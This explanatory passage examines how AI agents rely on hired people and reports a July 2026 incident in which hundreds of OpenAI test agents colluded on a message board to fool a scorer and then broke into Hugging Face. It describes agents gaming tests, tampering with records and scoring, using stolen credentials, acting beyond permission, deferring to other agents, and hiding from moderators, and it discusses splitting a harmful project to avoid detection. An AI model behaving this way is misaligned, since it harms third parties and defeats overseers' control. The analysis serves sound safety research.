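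The site has far more workers than jobs. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, while YeckehZaare's searches found 980 listings, and more than half of the 779 tasks had been cancelled. In February the median pay was $25. The listings then had room for 12,049 workers, and clients had filled between 0.8% and 2.5% of those places, depending on which figure in Mehta and Deshkumar's paper is right. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for $20 an hour and then for $5. According to Futurism's *Boss Moves*, he received no messages on his first afternoon and earned nothing in two days of trying.

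Hundreds of thousands of people signed up to do odd jobs for software, but too few jobs arrived. This suggests that agents aren't yet hiring people on a large scale, at least on this site, and that a shortage of willing workers isn't what holds agents back.

### Fitting out the bakery

A building project takes far more work than a ten-minute walk. Suppose the baker has won the lease, has to go abroad, and asks the program to turn the shop into a bakery by June. The program needs a builder, an electrician, a firm to install the flue, and several strong people to bring in the oven.

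If the baker provides the budget, money is the agent's smallest difficulty. An agent without a backer would first have to earn the money or attract it, as Truth Terminal did. It could hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, but most builders want a bank transfer, and banks check who owns an account.

Identity requirements are harder for the program to meet, because the council wants a named applicant for the flue and the electrician wants to know whom to sue over an unpaid bill. However the program describes itself in an email, it can't be the legal party to any of these agreements. On RentAHuman, by contrast, 30.9% of the tasks in May asked workers for something that identified them, while the workers could not confirm whether their client was a person.

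Escrow partly makes up for this, because a worker doesn't have to trust the client to have the money, but the worker still has to trust the client to approve the work. One of the two researchers behind the February count applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The client never accepted the application or paid. The researcher lost only a minute's work, but a builder could lose six weeks' wages the same way. For a job of that length, people usually want a deposit, payments at agreed stages, and a client with a reputation to protect. An agent could build a reputation by paying promptly for years, if it kept the same name and its owners kept it running.

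The program must also find out whether the work is any good. Photographs were the most common visual proof on the site, requested in 37.1% of the tasks. A photograph can show that a flue comes out of the roof, but not whether a joint inside the wall leaks smoke. The program could pay a second stranger to inspect the work, but it would have to judge whether that person knows anything about flues, and both strangers would have a reason to report that all is well if their pay depended on it. A licensed inspector is a safer choice, because inspectors can lose their licences for false reports. The program would then be relying on qualifications and penalties that people created for one another, just as a human owner who knows nothing about flues does.

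Unlike the bakery, a harmful project might need secrecy. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent gains all human physical capabilities by hiring people, such as driving cars and moving objects. But it gains them only for jobs that somebody will accept, and every person it hires is a possible witness. Suppose each worker has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and telling someone. With 40 workers, the chance that at least one tells someone is 1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>, or about 55%. With 200 workers, it is 98%.

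Dividing a project into innocent-looking pieces would lower the 2%, and workers on RentAHuman see only the description of their own task, so a worker's good conscience is not a sufficient safeguard. But somebody has to fit the pieces together, and the people who do so see more of the whole project. The site can also screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 51 of the suspicious listings in their sample and only one harmless one, though they warn that a careful poster could get round them by rewording.

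Most of these difficulties would be familiar to a property developer who works from another country and never visits the site. Such developers regularly finish buildings through architects, lawyers and inspectors. The program mainly lacks the developer's legal standing. A developer can sign the contract, be sued for breaking it, and go to prison for fraud, which gives strangers a reason to rely on the developer's word. The developer could also fly to the site if everything went wrong, while the program would have to find another person to send. Luna's handling of its employees suggests that the program might not detect that need in time.

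### Other people's computers

A bodiless agent depends on people even when it isn't hiring anyone. The baker's program runs on a computer in somebody's data centre, which needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. The language model company, the email provider or the bank could each stop the bakery project in an afternoon by closing an account, even without understanding the plan.

This gives a few people a great deal of control, if they know something is wrong and agree to act. It gives much less to the many others whose work the program needs. A technician who replaces a failed disk usually has no idea which programs were using it, and an engineer at a power station can't cut off one program without cutting off everybody else. Similarly, chief executives depend on farmers for food, but no single farmer has much control over them.

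This dependence matters most for the extreme plans that worry Carlsmith, in which an AI system takes power from people altogether. A reader in a discussion at Understanding AI quotes the observation that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines and underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. As long as this is true, an AI system that killed or drove away the people who do this work would eventually lose its electricity. A system could avoid this by keeping these workers in their jobs, either by paying them or by hiding what it was doing.

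The reader expects robots to catch up soon, and suggests banning those that can do such work so that computers keep needing people to maintain them. Companies are instead working toward such robots. In October 2026 HUMXN (2026) began paying for plumbing, electrical and heating work in homes in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami to turn the tradespeople's work into training data for robots. Having such data is still far from having a robot that can mend a power line in a storm. But once a robot learns a repair, a planner that controls the robot could include that repair in a plan without needing anyone's consent.

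## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: software agents acting together

A planner that hires people for a harmful project has to find willing ones and hope they keep quiet. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents recruited one another instead of hiring people, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to work together or to attack Hugging Face.

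Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole break-in over a weekend. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. OpenAI later let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, examine the records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the agents' written reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the best evidence of what the agents were trying to do.

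### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the "flag". Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no way to reach the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation, and gave some enough computing time to run for days.

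On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took no more than four hours to develop a way to produce the flag the test asked for on any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such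 check, and METR notes that the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags.

The attack grew out of that effort. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

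### A shared goal

OpenAI had given each agent the goal of passing its own task. On the board, the agents took on a broader goal of finding a way to fool the scorer that would work for all of them. METR believes that most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack went into three projects serving that goal. In these projects, the agents tried to swap the software they had to hack for an easier version, alter the records of their own actions, and tamper with the scoring.

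The best evidence that the agents shared the goal is that some risked their own scores to help others pursue it. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never watch the scorer at work. These agents arranged for a report to reach the board after they had submitted, when only other agents could use it. After two days of attempts, one such report showed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An agent working alone could not have done this experiment, because it would have stopped running before the result came in.

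The agents had not always volunteered freely. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing time left, or that believed the scorer would fail them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, and others urged it on. It eventually reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This reasoning reflects concern for its own prospects as much as generosity, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to spend its last hours on an experiment for others.

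### Subgoals and the division of work

PHASEONE10841 was running out of time when a second agent with the same task and a much larger allowance found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent the second agent its notes and handed over the research. The second agent then divided the work among others, sending hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often divided their pieces further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent.

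The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could "own" a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, an agent called B was responsible for a file, and no other agent was allowed to replace it. The file disappeared, and B did not answer. A teammate had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place after hearing no veto. B later came back and thanked it.

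Other attempts went badly. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent kept blocking a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. The agents on the board were less orderly than a company, but they had real subgoals and waited for one another's results before taking the next step.

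### Predicting how others would respond

Most of the agents' planning depended on a wrong prediction about the scorer. Acting on it still counts as strategic action, which doesn't require a correct prediction. The agents also drew consequences from it, warning newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task because they expected the scorer to search the record for the first place that flag appeared.

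One agent planned in the full sense when it used numerical estimates to weigh an experiment on the scoring process. It put the chance that the known flag would be accepted at more than 90%, and judged that the experiment would help only if the flag was rejected. It also thought the risk of ruining its own task might exceed 20%. The agent dropped the experiment minutes before submitting.

There is less evidence that the agents predicted how people would respond. One chose among stolen accounts based on which looked established enough for a dataset's owner to approve its request. Another wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR searched the records for attempts to deceive humans and found few, most of them weak, while the agents focused far more on automated checks.

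### Building on one another's work

The agent that found the credentials posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal data. Another agent reproduced the result and shared it, and hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon a different agent gained deeper access and began coordinating the rest. No single agent had to carry out the whole plan, because the results stayed on the board when an agent stopped running. The agents also read the board constantly, whereas Luna's handbook didn't help until somebody told Luna to look at it.

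The records were so long that METR's investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR warns that the model's summaries may make the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agents' messages are stronger evidence, because METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its records.

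### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

METR had its analysis program label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
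| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, but the ranking fits what the agents believed. They could already produce the flags, and many were sure that no legitimate solution existed, so stealing an answer would have gained them little, and they needed to know what the scorer would accept.

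Early coverage in The Decoder gave a simpler explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver. This explanation overlaps with METR's, because the record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution and also show how the scorer had judged it. But METR's account better explains why agents carried on for days after they had the flags.

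Many of the agents had only a vague idea of how Hugging Face would help. One that became a leading coordinator of the attack hoped that old logs might contain something new, even if every attempt in them had failed. PHASEONE10841's successor wanted to know whether Hugging Face's computers were connected to the test, though it thought this unlikely. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it assigned found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards.

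### Strategy, persistence or imitation

This behaviour has at least three possible explanations. The agents may have been acting strategically, choosing actions for their predicted effects. They may have been too persistent, treating an impossible task as one that needed more effort. Or they may have been imitating the hackers in their training text.

Agents behaved differently depending on whether their tasks were solvable, which is evidence against imitation as the main cause. Every ExploitGym task is about hacking, so imitation should have made agents behave like hackers on all of them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Both patterns are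 consistent with excessive persistence.

The behaviour had begun before this test, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to break into an internal service to reach them. Four days later, another agent left a note in that service asking whether anyone had a missing protein file. Training had sometimes rewarded such efforts. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it, so the agent took control of parts of the system it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and was rewarded.

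Imitation may still explain some of the agents' style. They called themselves a "swarm", and one asked another to accept "permadeath". They may have learned many of their methods from text about security. But hackers in stories usually try to escape their pursuers, while these agents focused on deceiving an imaginary scorer and gave little thought to the humans who could switch them off. Some of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown, so they could not have copied those attacks from a text.

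Persistence and strategy are easier to combine as explanations. Persistence explains why an agent kept going after deciding its task was impossible, and strategy explains why it recruited others, divided the work and abandoned experiments that seemed too risky. Persistence alone doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others. OpenAI traces the cooperation partly to training in which agents worked together through an approved tool, and thinks the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool.

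The agents also influenced one another's judgement. One recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another wrote "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. It had no good reason to do so, just as Seymour Cash had no good reason to obey a forged order from the company's board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

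A direct test would be to tell some of the agents that nobody checks how they got the flag. Strategists should then hand it in and stop, because further work would serve no purpose, while agents acting out a hacker story might carry on. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of causal test to identify agents, but METR could not run it because OpenAI had restricted access to the model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI did find that the instructions and software it uses for customers can cut the tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold. This finding fits all three explanations, because new instructions could change a strategist's goal, an agent's willingness to stop or the character it plays.

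### Power and plans beyond the test

The agents had part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining and keeping power. Two-thirds of those in METR's sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and some reasoned that general capabilities would be useful to the group whatever its members were working on. OpenAI says some stopped considering their own tasks and pursued access for the group. This is a small version of the power-seeking Carlsmith describes.

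The agents had a much poorer understanding of how to keep power. They did not seem to expect Hugging Face to notice hundreds of intruders and remove them. When their access failed on 13 July, one agent guessed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait. METR also found no sign that the agents had prepared for the sudden loss of their main coordinators on 12 July.

Researchers saw more resistance to human control in an earlier episode on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page, and that agents tried to hide. The activity stopped abruptly after the wiki received visits that the researchers linked to OpenAI. Moving to a backup page takes some foresight about what moderators will do, but it falls far short of having a model of how to stay in power.

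There is also no good evidence of a plan that reached beyond the test. The main effort lasted about five days, whereas a long-range plan, as defined here, takes weeks. Almost all of that effort was aimed at passing ExploitGym. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain control of an internal OpenAI service. But OpenAI gives no indication that the earlier agents had left these things for later agents to find.

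METR's evidence on this question is limited. OpenAI restricted the investigation to events up to 13 July, so it did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI itself. It also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Harm without a body or a goal of one's own

Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and call in outside specialists, and its staff worked around the clock. The agents caused all of this through network connections alone. Their initial goal was not their own in Jaeger's sense, since OpenAI had told them to pass a test. One agent, which had no stake in its own survival, ended its run early to help with that test, and the damage to Hugging Face would have been no greater if that agent had feared death.

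OpenAI has also disclosed an earlier case, and has found no evidence connecting it to the July break-in. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work found six publicly exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a repository on the site. The tokens let the agents act through those users' accounts.

OpenAI staff had chances to stop the agents sooner. Around the same time in May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using such a board during an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response. Staff could have acted on them without first deciding whether the agents had intentions of their own.
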